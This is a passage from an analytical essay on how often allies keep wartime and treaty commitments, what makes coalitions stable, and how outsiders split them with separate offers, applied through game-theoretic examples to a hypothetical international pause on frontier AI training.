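The measured rate of kept promises also depends on whether researchers count allies or alliances. Suppose nine members of a ten-member alliance promise to help the tenth, and eight of them do. A researcher who counts allies records eight promises kept out of nine, while one who counts alliances may record a single violation. Chiba and colleagues produce estimates at both levels. Two-thirds is probably the best single figure for the whole period, but it is only approximate.

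### The low rate after 1945

By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, the United States has kept no alliance promises since 1945. Storm examines the cases and finds only five in which the United States was obliged to defend someone. Two of the five arose from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have helped one without fighting the other.

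Another case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan. The American navy escorted supply ships towards the islands, and China did not take them. But in the data, an ally keeps its commitment only if it enters the war, which means losing at least 100 people in battle or contributing at least 1,000 troops to the fighting. The treaty set no such standard. In most of its two-country defence treaties, the United States promises only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

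Researchers also leave out conflicts that are not wars between states. NATO members have invoked their collective defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and researchers exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

Storm would therefore count weapons, bases and political support as allied help, and would measure reliability on a scale. This would describe 1958 better, but it would also make a promise easier to keep. A government that expected troops and received rifles might reasonably feel abandoned. The coding rules also don't explain the whole fall. An unpublished 2003 paper, which Storm knows only through other scholars, found that allies intervened alongside their partners 52 per cent of the time from 1816 to 1991, which is also well below the figure for the years before 1945.

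### What predicts a broken promise

Leeds found in 2003 that states were more likely to break their alliance commitments if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. This fits the idea that governments usually mean to keep the alliances they sign and break them when circumstances change. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their commitments. Leeds attributes this to their having less to lose by doing so.

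Alliances also end in peacetime. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 two-member alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. A violation ended 34 per cent of them. Members agreed to replace another 25 per cent with treaties containing different obligations. A further 16 per cent had served their purpose, and 11 per cent ended because an outside power conquered a member. Counting every ended alliance as a betrayal would therefore greatly overstate how often states betray each other.

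Leeds and Savun measured how each member's situation had changed since it signed, rather than within five-year periods as earlier researchers had done. They found that alliances were more likely to end early when a member became much stronger or weaker, when its political system changed, when it faced less danger from outside, or when it formed a new alliance with another state. Changes in strength matter because a stronger member needs its ally less and a weaker one has less to offer.

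Of the predictors of a broken commitment, a new alliance is the most similar to the outside offers that ended several wartime coalitions. But it may not cause the break, since a government that has already decided to leave has good reason to look for a new partner first.

Leeds and Savun also found that democracies were less likely to violate an alliance, and that members more readily renegotiated alliances with a fixed term. Gartzke and Gleditsch dispute the finding about democracies, arguing that they may be less reliable allies. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies tend to arise in peaceful regions, where states can spend less on their armies and power is less concentrated. Rivals seldom attack such states, so their allies seldom have to choose whether to help. After accounting for this, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. A summary of their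 work by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, attributes reliability to a state's strategic position and its opportunities to back out.

The objection that alliances are rarely tested applies most to studies that include untested alliances. Leeds's 2003 study looked at alliances that war had tested, so the rarity of tests cannot by itself explain its result. But a democracy in a safe region may face easier tests than a dictatorship surrounded by enemies, so the type of government is weak evidence about whether a particular state will keep its word.

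### Leaving a war already under way

An ally that joins a war and later makes a separate peace breaks a different promise from an ally that never joins. Data on alliance reliability can leave out the first kind of violation. Russia, for example, fought beside France from 1914, so it kept its promise of help under the rule that an ally must fight on its partner's side, but its exit in 1918 broke its pledge not to make a separate peace.

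Alex Weisiger studied these exits directly in *Exiting the Coalition* (2016). He collected data on each country's troop numbers on each front and on battle deaths. Because these figures change during a war, he could test whether a country's risk of leaving rose or fell with its military situation, which would have been impossible using only each country's size or type of government at the start of the war.

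Weisiger found that countries fighting apart from their partners were more likely to abandon them. He argues that such countries make good targets for a wedge strategy, an enemy's attempt to split a coalition by dealing with one member. A deal with a country that holds a front alone can free every enemy soldier there, whereas the enemy has to keep fighting if another coalition member remains on that front. Geography may not fully explain the pattern, because partners with different aims often send their armies to different places, as Prussia and Britain wanted to do in 1794, and those differences may also lead one of them to leave.

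Countries were also more likely to leave when their coalition had done badly in recent fighting. A member that expects defeat has less to gain by staying, and may hope to get better terms by settling before the others. Here too, cause and effect can run both ways, because a government already thinking of leaving may hold back its troops, and the coalition may lose battles as a result.

Russia in 1917 fits both patterns, since it fought largely on its own front and was losing. Britain in 1712 is an exception to both, because its troops served beside the allied army in Flanders and the war was going well. Weisiger's findings describe a difference in risk across many wars, so a coalition winning on a shared front could still lose a member whose aims had changed.

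In *Fighting to the Finish* (2012), Ajin Choi argued that democracies are more likely than other states to stay with their partners until a war ends. One possible reason is that a democratic leader needs many people's agreement to reverse a policy. But the same institutions can bring a peace party to power, as they did in Britain in 1710. Nieman and Gibler's work gives another reason to be cautious about Choi's claim, although they studied whether states kept alliance promises, not whether they left wars early.

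Eric Min's *Speaking with one voice* (2022) examines an earlier step, the decision to negotiate, using data on two centuries of wars between states and a close study of the Crimean War. Min measured how unevenly partners shared the military burden. A coalition scores 1 if one member contributes everything and 0.25 if four members contribute equally. The median score was 0.66, so one member usually carried much more than an equal share.

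Min found that the likelihood of negotiations depends on this balance and on recent victories and defeats. The results held when he measured success over 30 or 90 days, and when he left out the Korean War, in which the United States had full operational control of its coalition's forces. His work supports Weisiger's view that battlefield events affect whether a coalition stays together. But it does not test Weisiger's claim about exits, because partners can negotiate together and a member can open talks without leaving.

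### When the winners fight each other

A coalition can also break up after it has achieved its goal. In 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other, according to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. The paper explains this with a game-theoretic model in which the winners' relative power changes after the war. A member that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to respect the original settlement once it is strong enough to demand more, so its partner may prefer to fight before then.

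Suppose A and B share gains worth 10 a year for two years, and a war between them would cost each side 1. The winner would keep everything. A would have a 50 per cent chance of winning this year, but only 20 per cent next year.

- If A fights now, it can expect half of 20, minus 1, which is 9.
- If A keeps the peace, it gets 5 this year. Next year B can reduce A's share to what A would expect from fighting then, which is a fifth of 10, minus 1. That is 1, so peace is worth 6 in total.

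A is better off fighting now, even though it would be content with an equal split in both years if it could trust B to honor that split.

If there were also a defeated enemy with an even chance of taking everything back once A and B fought, fighting now would be worth only 4 to A. Peace would be worth 5 even if B took everything in the second year, so A keeps the peace. In the paper's full model, too, the threat from a powerful defeated side can stop the winners from fighting each other.

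In the historical data, war between the winners was also more likely when power shifted among them, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. The data cover only 26 coalitions, so a few wars could strongly affect the result.

### Alliances that no war tested

Storm calculates that 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a war that counted as a test, compared with 53 per cent of those active earlier. Most of the defence alliances in the main dataset, 161 of the 265 up to 2003, date from 1945 or later. NATO has never faced a test that meets the researchers' criteria.

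Untested alliances may be the most reliable, because a rival that expects an ally to fight has good reason not to attack. It will look instead for a victim whose allies seem unlikely to fight. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons strengthen this effect, which would help explain why major powers rarely appear in their data.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would always help, and 20 weak ones, whose members would help 30 per cent of the time. If rivals attacked a member of every alliance, allies would keep 86 per cent of their promises. But if rivals attacked members of only 2 firm alliances and 10 weak ones, allies would keep 5 of 12 promises, and a researcher would report a rate of 42 per cent.

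Governments' caution about what they sign biases the figures in the opposite direction. A leader who doubts the country would fight can refuse an alliance or seek looser wording. President Eisenhower avoided firm commitments, and the United States joined more than a third of its post-war defence alliances while he was in office. Treaties that require little are easy to keep, so a high rate of fulfilment may partly reflect modest promises. Nobody has measured the two biases well enough to say which is larger.

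### Treaties that restrain a technology

None of these datasets covers treaties that limit a technology. In most of the cases, a government had to decide once whether to send its army to help an ally. Under a limit on frontier AI training, each member would have to hold back for years and decide again whether to comply whenever a new chip or method made training cheaper. A 75 per cent rate of fulfilment in war is therefore no basis for giving such a treaty a 75 per cent chance of surviving.

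A long-term agreement could be fragile even if every member were very reliable. If each of ten members had a 99 per cent chance of staying in any given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would remain after ten years would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Real decisions would not be independent, because one departure could encourage or deter others.

Neutrality and non-aggression pacts are the nearest comparison, since their members promise to refrain from something. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that neutrality pacts were honoured 78 per cent of the time and non-aggression pacts 37 per cent, rates too far apart to give a useful forecast. The lower figure may partly reflect the fact that rivals often sign non-aggression pacts because they distrust each other, as the United States and China would in an AI agreement. It is also probably too pessimistic, because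 the researchers looked only at wars and so left out the years in which a pact's members lived at peace.

The data also deal mostly with conduct that everyone can see, such as whether an army marched. Hidden data centres would be much harder to count, so a study of broken promises about AI would miss any breach that inspectors had not found.

Leeds and Savun's findings about peacetime may apply to an AI treaty better than any of the rates do, because they concern changes in what an agreement is worth to its members. Advances in AI could shift the balance of power between members faster than most of the changes in their data. Their result on external threats also suggests a risk for a treaty based on fear of AI. If members restrained themselves and no disaster followed, some governments might conclude that the danger had been small and that they no longer needed the agreement.

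## When a joint commitment holds without an outside enforcer

Over the past two centuries, allies have kept perhaps two-thirds of the commitments that wars tested, though no court could force them to. One likely reason is that they expected to need each other again. In Gan's game of an AI pause, the countries choose only once, with payoffs of C = 2.5 for joint restraint, R = 1.0 for a race, T = 3.2 for advancing alone and S = 0.6 for the partner left behind. If they choose again every year, a country that advances alone can lose its partner's restraint in every later year.

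### Repeated choices

Suppose the payoffs are yearly amounts, which goes beyond Gan's own game. Suppose also that each country promises to hold back until the other advances, and then to advance every year from then on. Game theorists call this a grim strategy. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. δ is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will still matter next year.

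- Complying brings C every year, which is worth C/(1 − δ).
- A breach brings T this year and R every year afterwards, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good if δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). With these payoffs the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32.

Most governments would easily meet this threshold if their partners could respond within a year, but a slower response makes it harder to meet. A government that gives each year 0.8 of the weight of the year before would still comply if a violator could enjoy its gain for five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but not if the gain lasted six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

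The calculation also assumes that partners can still punish the violator later. Gan assumes instead that a country which breaks out and goes unanswered for too long has won for good. Suppose a breach has a chance p of being decisive, so that the violator keeps T every year. Compliance then requires δ(1 − p) to be at least 0.32. A government with a δ of 0.9 would comply only if p were below about 65 per cent, and if every breach were decisive, even the most patient government would not comply. Repetition therefore protects a trade agreement, where a violator can gain a few good years, better than it protects a limit on a technology that might give the violator a permanent win.

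### False alarms and forgiveness

Partners may also punish a member that has done nothing wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean a member is secretly selling more, or only that customers are buying less. If the firms ignored low prices, all of them would cheat, so they start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level and restrict output again after a fixed time. No firm in the model cheats, but weak demand still causes price wars.

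Noise also limits how much cooperation the members can sustain. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that even the best trigger-price cartel generally produces more than would maximise its members' joint profits. Its output tends to rise further when there are more firms or demand is less predictable.

Suppose inspectors monitoring the pause catch half of all breaches each year but wrongly report a compliant country one year in ten. If any report ends the pause for good, the threshold for δ rises from 0.32 to 0.57. Even if every country complied, the pause would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A temporary suspension works better. For governments with a δ of 0.9, returning to competition for two years after each report is enough to deter a breach. The agreement is then worth an average of about 2.3 a year to each country, compared with 1.8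 under the grim strategy.

Punishing a real breach is difficult for a different reason: the injured country has good reason to forgive. Once the pause has ended, both countries get 1.0 a year and could get 2.5 by resuming it. But a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if its members would not all prefer to skip a punishment when it is due.

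One solution is to reward the injured country for punishing. The violator holds back for a year while its partner advances, and then both resume the pause. The partner gets 3.2 in that year, so it has no reason to forgive early. The violator gains 0.7 from its breach and loses 1.9 a year later, so the threshold for δ rises only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.37. But in frontier AI the violator would have to give its rival a year's head start, and a government might reasonably fear that it would never catch up.

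### A condition for deterring a breach

A decisive breach leaves no later rounds, so deterrence has to work within a single decision. Four more quantities then matter:

- q is the chance that the partners detect the breach early enough to respond.
- b is an outside offer, which the member keeps even if its partners catch it.
- g is a side payment that the member gets for complying.
- f is a penalty on top of the harm the violator suffers when its partners start advancing too.

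Complying is worth C + g. A breach is worth T + b if the partners miss it and R + b − f if they catch it in time, so on average it is worth T + b − q(T − R + f). The member has no reason to breach if

q ≥ (T + b − C − g)/(T − R + f).

This calculation uses the payoff table and leaves out false alarms. In the simplest case, which Gan derives, there is no offer, side payment or penalty, and the chance of detection must be at least 32 per cent. This equals the threshold for δ because a certain loss that counts for 0.32 of its size deters as well as a 32 per cent chance of losing the full amount.

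The values of b, g and f below are invented to show how each one changes the result.

| Outside offer b | Side payment g | Penalty f | Detection chance needed | Largest open offer the coalition survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 27% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20% | 2.6 |

A side payment of 0.3 reduces the chance of detection needed for the commitment to hold from 41 to 27 per cent. A penalty of 0.3 would reduce it only to 36 per cent, because the penalty falls only on violators that the partners catch. However, the formula assumes that a violator loses the side payment even if nobody notices the breach. If the violator keeps receiving the payment until its partners catch it, the payment has the same effect as a penalty, and the figure falls only to 36 per cent.

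The last column of the table covers open separate deals, for which q is 1. The condition then becomes

b ≤ C − R + g + f.

T drops out of the limit only if the partners respond by advancing too. If they impose the penalty but keep holding back, the leaver still gets T and the limit falls to C − T + g + f. In the last row of the table, it would fall from 2.6 to 0.4.

### How many states will stay

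A state that leaves a two-member coalition loses the benefit of its partner's restraint, but a state that leaves a larger one can often free-ride on the members that stay.

Suppose ten states could each restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 3.5, but each of the ten, including that state, gains 1. No state would act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

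Some of them can form a coalition whose members restrain themselves only if that leaves them better off as a group. In a coalition of four, each member gets 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get −0.5 from continuing to restrain themselves, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. All four therefore stay. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member that left would get 4 because the remaining four would continue, so one leaves.

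Under a test that economists took from the study of cartels, a coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also require an agreement to be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would without it. They found that agreements meeting both conditions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries negotiating.

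They also found that members could use their gains to pay others to join, but only with some form of commitment. In the example, a fifth state would need 2.5 to compensate it for joining, and the four existing members would gain 4 in total from its restraint, enough to cover the payment. The payment would keep the fifth state in, but each of the original four would then get about 0.9 by staying and 4 by leaving, so they would have a reason to leave unless something else bound them.

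The stable number of coalition members is the smallest whole number greater than what a state loses by restraining itself divided by the benefit its restraint brings each state. Coalitions are therefore largest where states have least to gain from cooperating.

| Cost of restraint | Members that stay | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
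| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly concluded from each of two models that environmental agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. In one model, states decide whether to join and how much to do. The other is a repeated game in which agreements must be renegotiation-proof.

The need for renegotiation-proof punishments can limit the ten-state coalition to four members as well. Suppose a violator must restrain itself for a year while all its partners stop. Each partner gets 1 during the punishment. If they forgive the violator instead, each gets 0.5 in a coalition of four, so they will punish, but 1.5 in a coalition of five, so they would rather forgive. A coalition of all ten states could avoid this limit by having only three members punish while the rest continued to restrain themselves. The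 violator would then lose much less, and compliance would need a δ of 0.83, compared with 0.28 under a grim strategy that everyone believed.

A country's size also affects whether it stays in a coalition. In the model from *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country gains from joining only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own, so countries of equal size form coalitions of two or three. A small country joining a large coalition would have to cut its emissions sharply, while the other members would cut theirs only slightly more in return.

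Outsiders may do more of what the members have given up, an effect called leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that leakage strengthens the incentive to free-ride. A limit on AI training could cause leakage if it left more chips and researchers for companies in countries that had not joined.

### Leaving together and looking ahead

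The cartel test checks one departure at a time and assumes nobody else joins or leaves. Neither assumption fits a coalition whose members can talk to each other.

Coalition-proof equilibrium allows for members leaving an agreement together as well as alone. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of members could gain by jointly switching to another plan that they would all keep to. A plan that the group's own members would abandon does not count, because it poses no threat to the agreement.

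Penalties that deter each ally from leaving alone may not deter two from leaving together. Suppose three allies each get 2.5 by staying. A single leaver would get 3.2 before any penalty, but the other two could together impose a penalty of 1, reducing that to 2.2. If two leave at once, the remaining ally can penalize each of them by only 0.5, so each gets 2.7. If staying while another ally leaves is worth 2.0, neither of the two has any reason to back out of the plan.

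Farsighted stability drops the other assumption. A member considering leaving looks ahead to where the coalition will end up after everyone else has reacted. In the ten-state example with a cost of 3.5, each member of a coalition of eight gets 4.5. If one leaves, the other seven get 3.5 each. Each of them would also rather leave, because departures would continue until four members remained, and outsiders would then get 4. The first leaver would therefore end up with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying, so the coalition of eight holds. It achieves a total payoff of 52 out of a possible 65, twice as much as the coalition of four. To get from four members to eight, four outsiders would have to join at the same time, because a single newcomer would soon leave again.

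Whether a coalition is forecast to hold therefore depends heavily on what members expect to happen after a departure. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the argument that only small coalitions are stable with the argument that a coalition of all countries can be. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews this literature and traces the disagreement to the models' assumptions. Models that use the cartel test produce small coalitions, while models that assume any departure destroys the whole agreement produce coalitions of all countries.

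That second assumption is hard to believe in the ten-state example. If one state left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by carrying on and nothing by giving up, so they would have good reason not to carry out a threat to give up.

### Goals that one defector can ruin

If only four states out of ten cut their pollution, they can still reduce the total by a useful amount. Other goals fail if even one capable state refuses. If the goal is to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable AI system, restraint by nine of the ten states able to build it may achieve very little.

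In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that any capacity sufficient to violate an AI agreement must be under control, wherever it is and whoever has it. They add that more actors could gain this capacity if the amount of compute needed keeps falling.

How much capacity a state needs to break an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in device that could prove or restrict how their owners use them. A state would have to tamper with many such chips to evade limits on developing AI, but it might need to break into only one to take a powerful model out of the controlled system.

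Whether such a goal makes cooperation easier or harder depends on what happens to the defector. Suppose each of ten states gets a benefit of 10 if all of them restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not, and restraint again costs each state 3.5. Free-riding is now impossible, because a state that defects loses the benefit too. If all the others restrain themselves, each state prefers to do the same.

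Each state has to trust the others, because a state that holds back while another defects gives up 3.5 and gains nothing. If it judges its nine partners separately, restraint makes sense only if it thinks each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to comply. With twenty capable states, it would need 95 per cent confidence in each of the other nineteen. Inspections could help even if nobody wanted to cheat, because they would give each government grounds for trusting the rest.

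The coalition's position is much worse if the defector expects to win. Each capable state then faces the temptation T − C, and the deterrence condition must hold for each state's own payoffs and outside offers. A coalition could deter nine members by a wide margin and still fail because the tenth defects.

### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaties in peacetime, usually without any threat of punishment. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, concluded that punishment matters little. They argued that states mostly fall short because a treaty is unclear, they lack the means to comply or circumstances have changed. On this view, partners should clarify the rules, offer help and make each other's conduct easier to see.

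Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called these scholars the managerial school and replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared a state to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. To judge a compliance record, one also needs to know the treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

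In one model, two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff sign a treaty to cut it. As the promised cuts get larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. The largest cut the countries can sustain is 37.19 per cent, which requires a threat to end the treaty forever after any violation.

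Several treaties fit the argument. The second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1979, let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both had planned anyway. Most of the early cuts in chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. Members of GATT, the old tariff agreement, used its sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

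Ronald Mitchell made a good point for the managerial school when he noted that a state that retaliates by breaking the same treaty also hurts partners that complied. In the ten-state example, if one state punished a violator by dropping its own restraint, every other state would lose 1, including those that had complied.

Mitchell's study of oil tankers supports part of each side's case. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. A new agreement in 1978 required them to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. The managerial school could attribute this to a better rule. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The inspections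 and the detentions probably depended on each other, since an inspector has to find a violation before a port can punish it.

Some deep agreements had no provision for punishment, such as the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, which reduced the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because one can usually say that a deep agreement held because its members' interests had changed. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

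Even so, their warning applies directly to a limit on frontier AI training. If governments set a cap that no company planned to exceed for two years, compliance would be perfect during that time, but nobody would learn whether the members would keep a cap that stopped a training run they wanted.

Downs and colleagues suggest that states might sustain a deep agreement by admitting only members that will seldom need to break it. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) also links depth to membership, with a model in which a dominant state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a great deal. A small group may be enough to lower tariffs among its own members, but a limit on dangerous AI training must include every state able to carry out such training, even the one most likely to break its word.

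## How an outsider splits a coalition with separate offers

A rival using a wedge strategy deliberately chooses which coalition member to approach, what to promise and when. If it chooses well, it can break up the coalition with an offer worth much less than the coalition is to its members.

### Rewards and threats

A rival can reward a coalition member for leaving or punish it for staying. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Timothy Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter rely on selective accommodation, which means giving concessions or other rewards to one opponent to detach it from the rest. A defensive state may do this to keep a lesser threat from joining a greater one, and an expansionist state may do it to stop potential opponents from uniting.

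Crawford illustrates each use with a case from the late 1930s. In April 1938 Britain agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, to try to keep Italy from siding with Germany. Italy signed a military alliance with Germany the next year anyway, though it stayed out of the war until June 1940. Germany had more success with the Soviet Union, which spent the summer of 1939 negotiating with Britain and France. In August Germany secretly offered the Soviet Union a free hand in eastern Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Bessarabia. Britain and France could not match this offer, because they had promised to defend Poland, and the Polish government would not let Soviet troops cross its territory.

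Rewards vary in how much the rival must give up. Crawford's later book, *The Power to Divide*, uses "appeasement" only for giving up a primary interest, which states rarely do to split an alliance. They more often make concessions or offer compensation, giving up something of secondary value. They can also endorse a member's position in a dispute with its partners. Crawford warns that the member may take even modest rewards as a sign of weakness and ask for more.

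Threats can take fewer resources than rewards, but they also remind a member why it wanted allies. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a study by CNA, an American research organisation, of six attempts by China or Russia to pull an American ally away between 2013 and 2021. Rewards generally worked better than coercion, though both countries often turned to coercion when rewards failed. Chinese pressure on Australia pushed its government closer to the United States.

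Among six cases, the analysts found only one clear success, Russia's sale of weapons to Turkey, which set Turkey against its NATO allies. The United States expelled Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme in 2019, but Turkey stayed in NATO, so even this success fell well short of a separate agreement to leave. Six cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and all six targets had a powerful protector. A coalition of more equal members, with nobody strong enough to protect the rest, might be easier to split.

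### Which member the rival approaches

A rival has to decide which member's departure would help it most and which member it has the means to win over. Crawford calls the value of a member's departure its strategic weight. A member has high strategic weight if its departure would deter the main enemy, delay a war, open a route for an army or lead other members to leave. Even a small state can have high strategic weight if it controls a vital strait or is the first of several waiting to leave. Reward power is the rival's ability to give a member what it most wants. In 1797 France had high reward power over Austria because French troops were occupying Venice, which Austria wanted.

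An outsider's own allies may limit what it can offer, as Italy limited what France and Britain could offer Emperor Karl when he approached them in 1917. Lee reports that Crawford therefore advises governments to consider the modest goal of persuading a coalition member to stay neutral. This usually takes a smaller offer than getting the member to change sides, and it may be enough.

*Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) examines the economic aid that major powers gave to their rivals' allies between 1960 and 2010. Such aid is risky for the donor because the ally might use it to strengthen the alliance the donor wants to weaken. The paper therefore predicts that donors will wait until the ally has fallen out with its protector. Donors did give more aid to allies whose foreign-policy positions were further from their protector's.

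This result is consistent with a rival looking for a chance to divide a coalition, but the study assumes that any aid to a rival's ally is at least partly meant to divide. It also doesn't test whether the aid worked. If rivals mostly approach members that are already unhappy, some of those members would have left without an offer, so counting departures after offers would overstate the effect of offering money.

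An offer of arms control can also divide a coalition. Crawford and Vu (2021) argue in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* that negotiations over strategic weapons can change how allies see a threat and how far they trust one another. In 1963, for example, the Soviet Union agreed with the United States and Britain to ban most nuclear tests. China, which was preparing its first test, denounced the treaty, and its split with the Soviet Union widened.

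### Buying three allies for the price of one and a half

The economist Ilya Segal set out a general theory of separate offers in *Contracting with Externalities* (1999). One party, the principal, offers contracts to several agents. Each agent's decision affects what the others get, and such an effect on someone outside the deal is called an externality. Segal showed that the principal can profit from contracts that lower everyone's combined payoff, if each contract reduces what the remaining agents would get by refusing.

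Suppose A, B and C are allies. Each gets 10 if all three stay. If one leaves, the other two get 4 each. If two leave, the third gets 0. A member that leaves gets only what the outsider pays it.

| Allies still in | What each gets by staying | Offer needed for the next departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 to A |
| 2 | 4 | 4 to B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to C |

The outsider has to add a little to each offer so that the member prefers accepting to refusing. Ignoring those small amounts, it pays 14 to break up a coalition that was worth 30 to its members. The other 16 is loss that nobody has to compensate. B and C each lose 6 when A leaves, and C loses another 4 when B leaves.

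The outsider may be content with A alone. For 10, it can reduce what the remaining allies get together from 20 to 8.

The outsider can also make all its offers at once. A does best to accept 10 whatever the others do, since staying could never bring it more. B can work this out, so it expects at most 4 from staying and accepts 4. C then expects to be alone. Offering each ally 5 would cost the outsider slightly more and might achieve nothing, because all three would do better by refusing together. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) describes this problem from the principal's side. The same offers can lead to several outcomes, and a principal that wants to be sure of the result may have to treat the agents unequally.

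Genicot and Ray (2006, *Contracts and externalities*) study a principal whose offers become more attractive as more agents accept them, because those who refuse are left with fewer free partners. They assume that the free agents always coordinate, so panic cannot explain their results. When the principal can approach each agent only once, it first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the others one by one with much worse offers, close to the least that any agent could get on its own.

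If the principal can keep making offers, Genicot and Ray find that very patient agents may hold out for a very long time, but they always give in eventually. Even with this delay, their average payoff is clearly below what they would get if all of them remained free. The model describes a coalition without defences, as it has no side payments between agents and no treaty binding them.

### How fear lowers the price

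The price is 14 if A trusts B and C to stay. Suppose instead that each ally thinks each of the others has only a 50 per cent chance of staying. If A stays, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting 10, a 50 per cent chance of getting 4 and a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing. That averages 4.5, so an offer of 4.5 is enough to get A to leave. Once A has left, B expects 2 from staying.

| Chance each ally gives the others of staying | Price of A | Price of B | Total |
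|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

B would probably trust C less after seeing A leave, and so would accept an even smaller offer. An outsider may therefore reduce what it has to offer more by spreading rumours of secret talks than by looking for an ally who would accept less.

A may also be afraid even if it doesn't doubt its partners' loyalty. If A refuses 10, the outsider can offer 10 to B, and if B accepts, A would get at most 4. If A believes the outsider would do this, it may accept anything above 4 now.

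An outsider with enough money might split the coalition while paying almost nothing. It could promise each of the three allies slightly more than 10 for leaving alone, slightly more than 4 for leaving with one other, and a token sum if all three leave. Leaving is then better for each ally whatever the others do, so all three leave and collect only the token sum. This works only if the allies believe that the outsider would pay the larger amounts, so a rival with a record of broken promises, like Hitler after 1941, could not do it.

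### What an offer does to the detection needed

In Gan's game of an AI pause, with no side payment or penalty, the deterrence condition requires the chance of timely detection to be at least (0.7 + b)/2.2, where b is the outside offer. An offer of 0.5 raises this minimum from 32 to 55 per cent.

| Outside offer b | Detection needed if the member trusts its partner | Detection needed if the partner is equally likely to stay or leave |
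|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 77% | Cannot deter |
| 1.5 | 100% | Cannot deter |

Inspectors who catch 60 per cent of breaches in time can deter a member from accepting a separate offer worth up to about 0.6. If the offer is worth more than 1.5, even certain detection does not deter the member.

The last column assumes that the member could respond in time if its partner left. In that case, doubt about the partner has the same effect as a larger bribe, because the member collects the bribe for certain but benefits from the pause only if its partner stays. A member that thinks its partner is 50 per cent likely to stay responds to an offer of 0.5 as a trusting member would respond to an offer of 1.0.

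### Negotiating only as a bloc

Coalitions have tried several defences against separate offers. The evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases, some from trade and debt rather than war.

One defence is to let only the coalition as a whole negotiate, so that the outsider cannot buy off A first and use A's departure against the others. If every member must agree to a deal, the outsider has to offer each of the three allies at least 10, or 30 in all.

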